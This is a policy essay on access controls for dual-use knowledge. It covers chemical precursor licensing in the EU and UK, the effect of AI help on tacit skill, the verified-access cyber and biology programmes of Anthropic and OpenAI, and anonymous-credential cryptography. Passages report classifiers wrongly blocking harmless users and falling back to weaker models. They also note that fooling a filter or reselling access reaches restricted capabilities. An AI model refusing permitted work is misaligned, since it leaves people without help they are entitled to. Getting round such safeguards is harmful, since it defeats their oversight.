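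The researchers concluded that the moderation succeeded in discouraging detailed discussion of synthesis. But while members posted graphic warnings about explosions and burns, they rarely gave specific advice on how to reduce the danger, probably because moderators would have closed the thread. Anyone the warnings didn't deter got almost no useful help. The researchers argued that the ban conflicts with a mission of helping people as they are, and that the forums should reconsider it.

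Their criticism is fair but limited, because the study can't show which policy would hurt fewer people. It covers 36 threads and doesn't follow anyone after a moderator turned them away. Some may have given up, and others may have gone to an unmoderated site. Moderators also can't always allow advice that makes a process safer without making it more likely to succeed. AI companies have the same difficulty with troubleshooting questions.

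### Gates on chemicals

A state can't easily withdraw chemical knowledge once it is published, but it can monitor and limit sales of the chemicals. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) explains that terrorists have made explosives from easily available chemicals, known as explosives precursors, and lists attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. A European Union regulation adopted in 2019 restricts private access to these chemicals and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.

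The regulation lets each country choose between a ban and a licence for private buyers. In the Commission's list of 28 countries (the EU members and Norway), 17 entries describe a ban and eight describe a licensing system, some of them for only a few substances. For Austria, Germany and Spain, the list gives the name of a law but not the approach it takes.

Where licences exist, officials must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record, according to a European Parliament summary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) also sets an upper concentration for each restricted chemical, above which no private person may have it, even with a licence. According to its preamble, legitimate private use above that limit is negligible and the risk outweighs it.

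The United States puts more of the burden on sellers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has taken companies to court for selling chemicals and components for illegal home-made fireworks. Some court orders limit what those companies may sell to customers without a federal explosives licence. Hobbyists notice these limits only when a supplier refuses to sell them a product or stops stocking it.

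Controls on drug ingredients are moving in the same direction. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees voted 85 to four in November 2026 for new rules. Online marketplaces would have to check that sellers are authorised before a listing goes live. The draft also includes safeguards for legitimate research.

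### The British licence for private buyers

Britain kept a licensing system after leaving the EU. The people it affects are often not amateur chemists at all. The UK government's *Consultation on the UK implementation of the European Union regulation* gives the examples of model engines, swimming pools and jewellery cleaning. The Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors* describes the process:

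1. The applicant proves their identity and address, gets another person to countersign the application and pays £39.50.
2. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, checks the applicant's criminal record and health. It automatically refuses anyone who could use a safer alternative for the stated purpose, and keeps the fee.
3. A successful applicant receives a licence for up to three years. It covers particular substances, concentrations and volumes.
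4. At each sale, the seller checks the licence and photo ID, then writes the transaction on the back of the licence.
5. The holder must tell the Home Office about any new conviction, and about changes in mental health or substance misuse that might affect safety. Otherwise the Home Office may suspend or revoke the licence.

Buying or possessing a regulated chemical without a licence, or supplying one to an unlicensed member of the public, is punishable by up to two years in prison.

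The Home Office's *Frequently asked questions*, since withdrawn, stated that applicants had to show a need for the chemical and declare even old convictions that the law normally lets people leave out. Witnesses at a Level 1 rocket flight, by contrast, never ask about purpose. An applicant for a chemical licence can lie about purpose, but the lie has to fit a particular chemical and amount, and the police also check the applicant.

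Sellers also have to report suspicious purchases, including failed attempts. Since October 2023 they have had 24 hours to do so, normally through an online form, and must include any information they hold that could identify the buyer. The same deadline applies to significant thefts and losses. Online marketplaces have to report as well.

Controls on these materials are weakest at the shop counter. When the government planned to extend licensing to strong sulphuric acid, used in car batteries and drain cleaners, it estimated that 18,500 shops sold the acid, each to between 1 and 30 customers a year. A shop assistant who sees so few buyers gets little practice at recognising an unusual one. The Home Office's *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2018) acknowledges that shops may forget or be afraid to report. Officials planned to test shops with undercover purchases.

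The same assessment counts 388 licence applications between September 2014 and early 2018. That is about nine a month, far fewer than amateur radio's 30,000 new licences a year. The low number could mean that few people needed these chemicals at home, that many switched to weaker products, or that some gave up or ignored the law. The assessment mentions no appeals, but doesn't give the number of refusals by the Home Office. The government expected the change on sulphuric acid to add about 1,500 licences, renewable every three years.

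### Results and costs

The best evidence that the system prevents attacks comes from suspicious-transaction reports rather than licensing. According to the 2018 assessment, these reports had already led to arrests for explosives offences and disrupted plots, though it does not give the number of plots. It also states that licensing had been "effective at preventing terrorist access" to dangerous chemicals, but does not publish the supporting data or quantify the benefits.

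Licensing can also fail to prevent attacks. The bombings in Manchester and at Parsons Green in London came in 2017, nearly three years after licensing began, and prompted the review behind the 2023 changes. The UK government later cited another attack, in Liverpool, when it consulted on those changes. We don't know how often licensing succeeds, because someone who gives up after reading the application form leaves no record. Officials also can't easily count people who switched to a chemical that wasn't on the list, a risk the Home Office acknowledges.

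European evidence has similar gaps. In the preamble to its 2019 rules, the European Union said that its 2013 rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. The Commission was evaluating the 2019 rules in 2025.

The measured cost to hobbyists is small. The Home Office put it at £42.50 per licence, which covers the fee plus £3 for half an hour spent on the form. It assumed this would deter nobody, although only 77% of people who answered an earlier consultation question had said they would keep buying at that price. It expected the 2018 changes to cost £4.6 million over ten years, with home users paying about £0.2 million and businesses nearly all the rest.

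Other harms are harder to value in pounds. An innocent customer may lose a sale or have to explain a hobby to the police. According to the assessment, shop staff might act on prejudice, and customers from minority ethnic or faith groups could suffer distress and isolation even after staff training. A licence holder also gives the state details of their health, convictions, storage address and intended experiments. An AI company that collected the same details would know far more about its users than it needs to answer most chemistry questions.

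Hobbyists have occasionally persuaded officials to abandon a proposed restriction. In the 2021–22 consultation, the UK government proposed upper concentration limits like the EU's, even for licence holders. Most of the negative responses came from members of the public, who said the limits would hurt licence holders disproportionately without making anyone safer. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) records that ministers dropped the proposal. Ministers must publish a review of the remaining changes by October 2028.

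Northern Ireland still follows the EU regulation, but its own rules referred to the repealed 2013 version. The Northern Ireland Office's *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025) says that updating them would allow officials to issue one class of private licence again, which implies that home users had been unable to get one. British restrictions had also reduced supplies there, and some people wrongly believed that they already needed a licence for the same chemicals as in Britain. Access controls can therefore exclude honest people because of a drafting error or a misunderstanding. The UK Rocketry Association expected no effect on its members, because other laws already prevent them from making motors.

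### Tacit skill and AI help

In open chemistry, a reader who finds a method still needs materials and the skill to make it work. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down, and sometimes they couldn't write it down if they tried.

Grund and colleagues report that people who make drugs at home usually learn from someone more experienced, by listening, watching and taking part. They cite an Australian paper that found fewer than 5% of makers had any formal training in chemistry. Recipes were easy to find online, but the quality of the result still depended heavily on the maker's skill, equipment and ingredients. In 2009, watson.fawkes wanted the forum to offer beginners simple procedures before theory, because people learn concepts by doing things.

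Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that this missing skill has protected the public more than secrecy has. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and determination and still failed often. Manuals have always circulated, but a manual can't tell a reader what went wrong in a particular attempt. An AI model may be able to. Klempner adds that more than half of the lone attackers in one study were socially isolated, so a patient assistant could take the place of a mentor they would otherwise lack. (Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI systems for safety, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.)

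Failure also wears people down. Klempner states a rule that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. If the effort grows by a factor of *k*, it doubles log₂ *k* times, so the share who continue is

(1/2)^(log₂ *k*) = 1/*k*

Suppose the number of people who persist is inversely proportional to the effort required. Quadrupling the effort would leave a quarter of them. If an assistant then halved that effort, half the original number would remain instead of a quarter. Real people surely don't drop out so regularly, but the rule shows why help with small setbacks could matter even when the assistant reveals nothing secret.

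AI help probably lowers the barrier posed by some kinds of tacit skill much more than others. Experts know how to diagnose problems, including which fault is likely, what to check first, and when a strange reading means danger. They can put much of this into words when asked, and an assistant can often do the same from a description or a photograph. Manual and sensory skills take practice with real equipment. An assistant can tell a beginner what to practise but can't do it for them, and the beginner may miss a detail that an expert in the room would have seen. The study of novices and biology tasks described earlier tested work at a computer, so it is better evidence about diagnosis than about manual and sensory skills.

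Suppose that one would-be attacker in ten can get the materials and, independently, one in ten has the skill (both figures are invented). Then one in 100 would have both. If AI help raised the share with the skill to five in ten, five in 100 would have both, and controls on materials would have to tighten until only one person in 50 could get them to bring the total back to one in 100. The two shares may not be independent, because an assistant that suggests substitutes for a restricted chemical would weaken the control on materials as well as reduce the need for skill. A company therefore has reason to treat questions about substitutes as carefully as questions about method.

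The same help could make honest beginners safer. A beginner mocked on a forum for asking a basic question can ask an assistant instead, and learn right away that their storage is dangerous or that they should stop. But, as with the fusor built with Claude's help, nobody else would read the answers and correct them.

A shop assistant may notice an unusual purchase without knowing what the buyer has asked a chatbot, while an AI company may see weeks of troubleshooting without knowing whether the user has bought anything. Combining shop and chatbot records would make some plots easier to spot, but it would also make the ordinary questions of every model-engine owner and home chemist available to the police.

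## AI companies' verified-access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified-access programmes, and the most developed ones are for cybersecurity. Security researchers who want an AI model's full help now apply to these companies. The application is similar to the one a home user in Britain makes to the Home Office to buy a restricted chemical, which includes proof of identity and a reason.

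Cybersecurity defenders spend much of their time doing what attackers do. A penetration tester breaks into a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester may need an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and the same code would work for a criminal.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes being blocked as an unverified user. He writes a German-language technology blog and reports security flaws to the people who can fix them. In September 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when a classifier stopped the answer and an older, weaker model took over. He had not been attempting any offensive security work. Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Van de Meer still thought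 the restriction was right, and wrote that he would have worried more if there had been none.

Anthropic divides risky requests into two groups. It refuses to help anyone with work that has almost no defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware. It blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw during a test, until the user passes a check. This is close to the design Wybitul proposed in 2025, which attaches a check to each category of risk.

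### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had two separate schemes until October 2026. Project Glasswing gave a group of organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, its most capable model, while the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on lesser models for vetted professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version on 6 October with three tiers. The company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives the conditions:

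| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Testing firms and organisations' own attack teams | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
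| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that test such systems | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, so a lone researcher with Defense Access can use the same model as a team testing a power grid, though with tighter filters. Some activities are blocked at every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Requests with a stated malicious purpose are also blocked, but this does not stop people who leave their purpose unstated.

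An individual needs a paid account, a physical government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. The applicant then describes their security work and accepts the terms, which let Anthropic keep their session data. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant sign-in and bans long-lived API keys, the codes that let a program use the model without a person logging in.

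This check establishes who the applicant is much better than what they do. Reviewers aim to decide in two days, so they can't watch anyone work, and the description of the work comes from the applicant. But Anthropic says that links it can check independently speed up a review, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Van de Meer, who applied shortly before the revision, offered his blog and public profiles. Defense Access is therefore closer to an amateur radio licence than to a rocketry certificate. Entry is fairly quick, and the company relies on being able to observe what people do afterwards.

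### Proofs from the security profession

Anthropic relies on other people's judgements when granting Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST, which assesses security testers, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. An organisation with its own attack team must document its security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves the test in advance. It must also supply evidence about the team, which can be members' professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

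Smaller firms have a separate route, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. The client reference is the closest the programme comes to vouching, but Anthropic does not penalise clients who recommend the wrong firm.

These proofs differ as evidence of intent. A certification in offensive security, like a rocketry certificate, is little evidence of intent, because a future criminal could study for it and pass. A CVE credit is modest evidence of good conduct, because the person found a flaw and got it into the public catalogue when they could have sold it or used it. However, an attacker could report a few minor flaws to build a reputation and keep the valuable ones.

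Organisations must also attest to controls on their staff, including background checks, company-managed devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. They can give access only to people on the team named in the application. These controls are useful because a large team is more likely to include somebody dishonest. If one tester in 1,000 would misuse the access (an invented figure), a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.999⁷⁵), compared with about 2.5% for a team of 25. An employer can observe its staff directly and notice some misuse, but Anthropic can't observe a person working alone in this way.

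Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and applicants must list the tasks that Red Team Access wouldn't let them do. Running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an applicant by itself, because Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most such operators.

An approval is much less portable than a rocketry certificate. Approval for one Anthropic account doesn't carry over to another account the same person uses at work, and it doesn't cover work for clients. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells. This permission is easiest to get when the firm's own staff run the model and the customer sees only a finished report.

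### Refusal, reapplication and withdrawal

An applicant whom Anthropic rejects keeps access to the general models and any lower tier it has approved, and can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Applicants cannot edit or cancel a submitted application. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The help page does not mention an appeal process.

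An earlier October version of the page gave more detail about why Anthropic might reject an organisation. According to that version, the company considered whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access and whether somebody might divert the capabilities, and it was more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The current version omits this list, so rejected applicants have less information about why they failed. The considerations seem reasonable, though, and Anthropic presumably still uses them.

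### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

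OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." OpenAI proposed to rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, and to automate the decisions over time. Relying on objective criteria resembles Tripoli's ban on certifiers adding their own conditions. Unlike Tripoli's certification flight, though, an identity check doesn't show whether the person can do the work.

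The programme now goes by the name Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its two tiers, Blue and Red, to 10 August. Blue covers defensive work and Red adds authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI takes them through these steps:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, turns on Advanced Account Security. This disables passwords and ordinary email recovery.
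2. They register a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy off it.
3. They verify their identity. The check runs through the company Persona and includes a government ID and signals such as the health of the device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
4. OpenAI decides. Completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval.

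Biometric Update gave 1 September as the date from which existing members would need the hardware key, but OpenAI's help page now gives 1 October. The key makes it much harder for a thief to use a verified account remotely. It is not evidence of the owner's intentions, and an owner can still share access by typing in other people's requests.

OpenAI gives individuals less access than Anthropic does. According to the latest OpenAI overview, Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users face the same safeguards as the public. Blue users can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, an intermediate model, if their employer has Red approval, but independent researchers with Blue can't. An independent researcher may be the better tester, but has no organisation to answer for them.

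Rocket flyers and radio amateurs can work their way up to the top level, but neither company gives individuals a way to do the same. An independent security researcher who uses the first tier responsibly for years stays in that tier. OpenAI mentions that some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. Access to the higher tiers depends mostly on the type of applicant, so these programmes offer very little graduated trust to people working alone.

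### Filters, permissive models and finished outputs

A company can separate its access tiers in several ways, and Anthropic mostly uses filters. Its public model, Claude Fable 5, made Mythos 5 widely available with dual-use cyber work blocked. The Cyber Verification Program loosens only those blocks for approved users, so a verified penetration tester who asks about a biological virus is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

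OpenAI has also trained separate models for its upper tiers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered defensive help when asked to demonstrate a published flaw in a test environment, but the same model did the task for a verified user. It refused when the verified user then asked it to try the exploit on a live system, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and had not meant it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

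That changed in November with GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says the new model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). It went first to a limited number of Red customers. When the restricted model is also the better one, defenders outside the programme lose some ability as well as convenience, so a wrong refusal harms them more.

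A third method is to give users the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. A user who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 before it gave more people direct access. The argument is sound for standard tasks like patching, but the method is less useful for unusual research, where users have to ask follow-up questions that the tool's maker didn't foresee.

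When access tiers rely on filters, the public model still contains the restricted knowledge, so an attacker who fools the filter can get it without being vetted. A developer could in principle build the tiers in during training, by confining the dangerous knowledge to a separable part of the model and loading that part only for approved users. An attacker who fooled the public version would then gain little, as long as the rest of the model had not learned the same knowledge from related material. The company would still have to decide whom to approve for the full version.

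### Biology and the requirement to belong somewhere

Biology programmes are stricter about who may apply. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organisations. The person who fills in the form must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised scientific education. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

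Anthropic has run its biology access partly by invitation. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to the life sciences, describes an invite-only Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted researchers, alongside the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had widened access by November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but weaker biology safeguards.

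Someone who studies plant genetics at home could prove their identity to OpenAI, but they would fail the entry conditions before anyone considered their project, because they have no affiliation to verify and no institution whose mission the work could fit. Registering a one-person company might satisfy the wording of the conditions, though OpenAI would still have to find the company credible. Anthropic's route is also for organisations, so home experimenters are left with the public models, however skilled or careful they are.

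A community lab, where amateurs share equipment and usually some supervision, has a better chance. It can be a legal organisation, and supervised education is on OpenAI's list of approved uses. But the applicant must also indicate on the form which of several statements apply to it, including one about having a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who monitors for them. The lab would have to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party made a claim over a use that broke the terms. A volunteer group could write the policies in a weekend, but it might not be able to responsibly promise to pay a large company's legal costs.

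The affiliation requirement has a reason behind it, because an institution can supply the close observers that hobby clubs rely on, such as supervisors, colleagues and safety officers. But affiliation is only a rough sign that these observers exist. The mentors at a small community lab may know their members better than a large university knows its visiting researchers, and OpenAI can't learn this directly from the form.

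How much a home experimenter loses depends on how often the public model transfers their questions to an earlier one. In June 2026, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash among AI researchers when it emerged that Claude Fable 5 would do this with some questions about biology, chemistry and security. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August cut these transfers for biology by about 85%. The update helps people whose questions were harmless, but does little for someone whose legitimate project involves dual-use material.

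Anthropic offered a smaller route to access in a call for research on rare diseases, which said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Applications closed on 2 August 2026. Reviewing projects suits unusual applicants better than reviewing employers does, because a small group can show that it has a good plan, but each decision takes more of an expert's time.

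### More monitoring for less filtering

In both cybersecurity programmes, users give up privacy to get fuller answers. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes Anthropic's programme as this kind of exchange. Anthropic keeps the data from members' sessions and by default requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. The data may include details of unpatched flaws in a client's systems, which would be valuable to a thief.

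Anthropic replies that it needs the records to detect misuse. This is hard to dispute, because an ID check reveals little about a user's intent and later behaviour is the best evidence the company will get. OpenAI similarly says it may limit permissive models where it can't see the user, the environment or the purpose. The same reasoning supports amateur radio's rule against coded messages, but nobody outside an AI company can check how the company uses what it reads.

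At the end of October, OpenAI caused a dispute by emailing Blue members that it would start using sessions on personal accounts to improve its models. Members were surprised because the security setting that Daybreak required had automatically excluded their data from training, and the email said that the new rule would apply despite that exclusion (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*). The rule was due to take effect on 29 November.

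Researchers feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The email had described a broader purpose, which was to improve models, "including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse." OpenAI may well have intended only what Matin described, but members could not have known that from the email.

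The change did not apply to business and enterprise customers. Anthropic's storage rules also favour organisations. Some can use the programme under an exemption from data retention, and the company plans to let eligible ones store the records in cloud systems they control. Individuals therefore accept the most monitoring but get only the lowest tier of access. They are monitored more closely because no employer is watching them, but these terms suit researchers who protect confidential sources or clients poorly.

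### Decisions without an outside check

OpenAI's practice is less objective than its stated aim. According to the overview, OpenAI weighs identity, risk and intended use, along with "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Reasonable reviewers could easily disagree about the last criterion. OpenAI also tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy has some justification, because an impostor could use a full list of checks to prepare. But it also means that honest applicants can't tell whether the problem is one they can fix, such as a blurred photograph.

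After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised and invited the users to apply again under the current rules, with no promise of approval. Users who had done nothing wrong lost access before they could requalify, whereas the FCC gave the radio licensees in Oklahoma 60 days to retake their exams before it changed their licences. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since someone with a wrongly verified account could do more damage in 60 days than a badly examined radio operator.

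Access also depends on location. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. The US government takes part in the review for Anthropic's top tier, which gives it some influence over which foreign organisations can test their own power grids with the best tools. Anthropic has said it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. The government's role brings an outsider into the review, but rejected applicants still have no one to appeal to.

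Both companies also answer critics by pointing out that unverified users can still ask for code reviews and help with patching known flaws. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. These measures protect many people who will never pass a check, but they don't help an independent researcher whose work consists of the tasks the filters block.

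### Resold access and open-weight models

Verification achieves little if approved users can pass on their access. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

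OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules against members passing their access on to others. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak or route other people's requests through it, and organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber must connect from approved network addresses. Anthropic can remove members who serve customers without permission. It also caps the number of users in its upper tiers and restricts reusable keys. These measures work well against theft and careless sharing. A member who deliberately sells answers is harder to stop, because the requests come from the right person on the right device. To catch this, the company has to notice that the member's work no longer fits the description in the application, which is another reason for it to read the sessions.

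Verified-access programmes can't control the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The company that made the model can't revoke a downloaded copy or see what its user asks. The British account of the autumn's attacks suggests that some attackers already find these models good enough, so restricting access to the strongest commercial systems can deny attackers the best AI help for a time but can't keep all AI help from them.

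The companies defend their programmes largely by arguing that early access gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window," a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before similar offensive abilities become widely available. Anthropic gave the same reason for Project Glasswing. A flaw that defenders patch during the window stays patched after attackers get an equally good model, so even imperfect access controls can do lasting good in cybersecurity if defenders use the time.

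The argument also makes delay and exclusion more harmful, because a maintainer who waits months for approval, or never qualifies, may get the strong model at about the same time as the attackers do. It applies poorly to biology, since a vaccine or a better detection system can take years to develop and no software update will protect people from a new pathogen.

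## Proving a qualification without revealing who you are

AI companies' verified-access programmes link a person's ID to the questions they ask. An anonymous credential could remove that link, because its holder can prove they have it without revealing who they are. For example, a rocket flyer could prove to an AI assistant that they had earned a Level 2 certificate without the AI company learning which member of the rocketry association they were.

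A credential involves three parties. The issuer checks that somebody meets a condition, such as passing an exam, and gives them the credential. The holder keeps it on a phone or computer. The verifier, here the AI company, checks the holder's proof and decides what to allow. The issuer normally knows the holder's name, since somebody has to supervise the exam or watch the flight. The holder is anonymous only if the issuer and the verifier can't identify them later by comparing records.

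An ordinary certificate number would fail that test, because the issuer that signed it could tell the AI company which flyer it belonged to. In the 1980s, cryptographers found a way for an issuer to sign a number without seeing it.

### A blind signature in small numbers

A digital signature is a number that only the issuer can produce but others can check. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the issuer publishes a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a second exponent *d* secret. The issuer signs a message *m* by calculating *m*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder when *m*ᵈ is divided by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* mod *n*, which gives back *m*.

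Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the holder wants the issuer to sign the message 5 without seeing it.

1. The holder picks a secret number, *r* = 2, and uses it to blind the message: 5 × 2³ = 40, and 40 mod 33 = 7. The holder sends 7.
2. The issuer confirms that this person has passed the exam and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, it returns 28.
3. The holder removes the blinding by dividing by 2, which gives 14.
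4. Later, the holder shows the verifier the message 5 and the signature 14. The verifier calculates 14³ mod 33 = 5, so the signature is valid.

Dividing by 2 works because the issuer also signed the 2³, and (2³)⁷ mod 33 = 2. So 28 is twice the signature on 5.

The issuer never saw 5 or 14. It may have recorded that it signed a 7 for a named person, but other messages could have produced the same 7, such as 10 with *r* = 16. As long as the holder chooses *r* at random, the issuer can't learn anything about the message from the 7. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, points out that this protection doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult. Someone with a future quantum computer could forge these signatures, but couldn't work out who had received an old one.

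Real systems need much larger numbers. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to find the private exponent, so anonymous tokens typically use a modulus more than 600 digits long. Real systems also need padding, which puts the message into a fixed, scrambled format before the issuer signs it. Without padding, a holder could square the signature 14 to get 196, which reduces to 31 mod 33. The result, 31, is a valid signature on 25, which the issuer never agreed to sign.

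### From single-use tokens to a hidden balance

Privacy Pass uses blind signatures to produce single-use tokens. Its developers created it in 2018 so that people using the anonymity network Tor would face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from the web security company Cloudflare, explains the steps. The holder's device generates a random number, gets a blind signature on it, and later gives both to a website. The website checks the signature and makes sure the number isn't on its list of used ones. Cryptographers call this one-time number a nullifier. If someone copies a token and tries to use it a second time, the website rejects it because the number is already on the list.

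Several large services use Privacy Pass. According to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Chrome uses it to help hide users' network addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private search. Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests, so anonymous access to an AI model already exists. But Apple's tokens aren't evidence that a user has training in microbiology or computer security.

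Single-use tokens are inconvenient for frequent users. According to Cloudflare, issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so 1,000 requests require about 500 kilobytes. A website also can't cancel an abuser's remaining tokens, because it can't identify which tokens are theirs.

Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) were meant to solve the traffic problem. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) defines a credential that its holder can show up to a fixed number of times. Nobody can tell that two uses came from the same person, a property called unlinkability. In Cloudflare's tests, a server needed 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 of the faster kind of single-use token, but checking each ARC use took longer than checking one of those tokens.

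ARC's future is now doubtful. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, stopped developing it on 22 July 2026, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* by Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026). The group had failed to find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. This matters even before such computers exist, because somebody could record today's exchanges and use them to identify people years later.

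Anonymous credit tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card whose balance the shop can't read. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, divide each use into a spend and a refund. Suppose that a holder has 10 credits and makes a request costing 3:

1. The holder's device reveals the credential's one-time marker and proves that the balance is at least 3. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier doesn't learn that the balance is 10.
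2. The verifier checks that the marker is new and adds it to the list. The old credential is now useless.
3. The verifier sends a refund, from which the device builds a new credential worth 7 credits. This has a different marker, which the verifier hasn't seen, so it can't connect the next request with this one.

If two people share a copy of a credential, only the first to spend it succeeds. They could still take turns by passing each new credential back and forth. The verifier can end the chain at any point by refusing the refund, which is a form of revocation.

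Schlesinger and Meunier list private access to AI models as a possible use of ACT. Cloudflare measured about 1.8 milliseconds of server time each time a credential is used, which would hardly be noticeable in a chat where the model takes seconds to answer. ACT is still a draft, and it requires the same organisation to issue and check the credential. A rocketry association therefore couldn't issue ACT credentials for an AI company to check. The company would have to accept some other proof first and then issue its own credentials.

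### Letting other organisations vouch

In June 2026, Mozilla published a design for passing on that first proof, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it developed with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. PACT is meant to help websites limit bots without identifying visitors. Apple has a working system for this, but Mozilla objects that it ties access to expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

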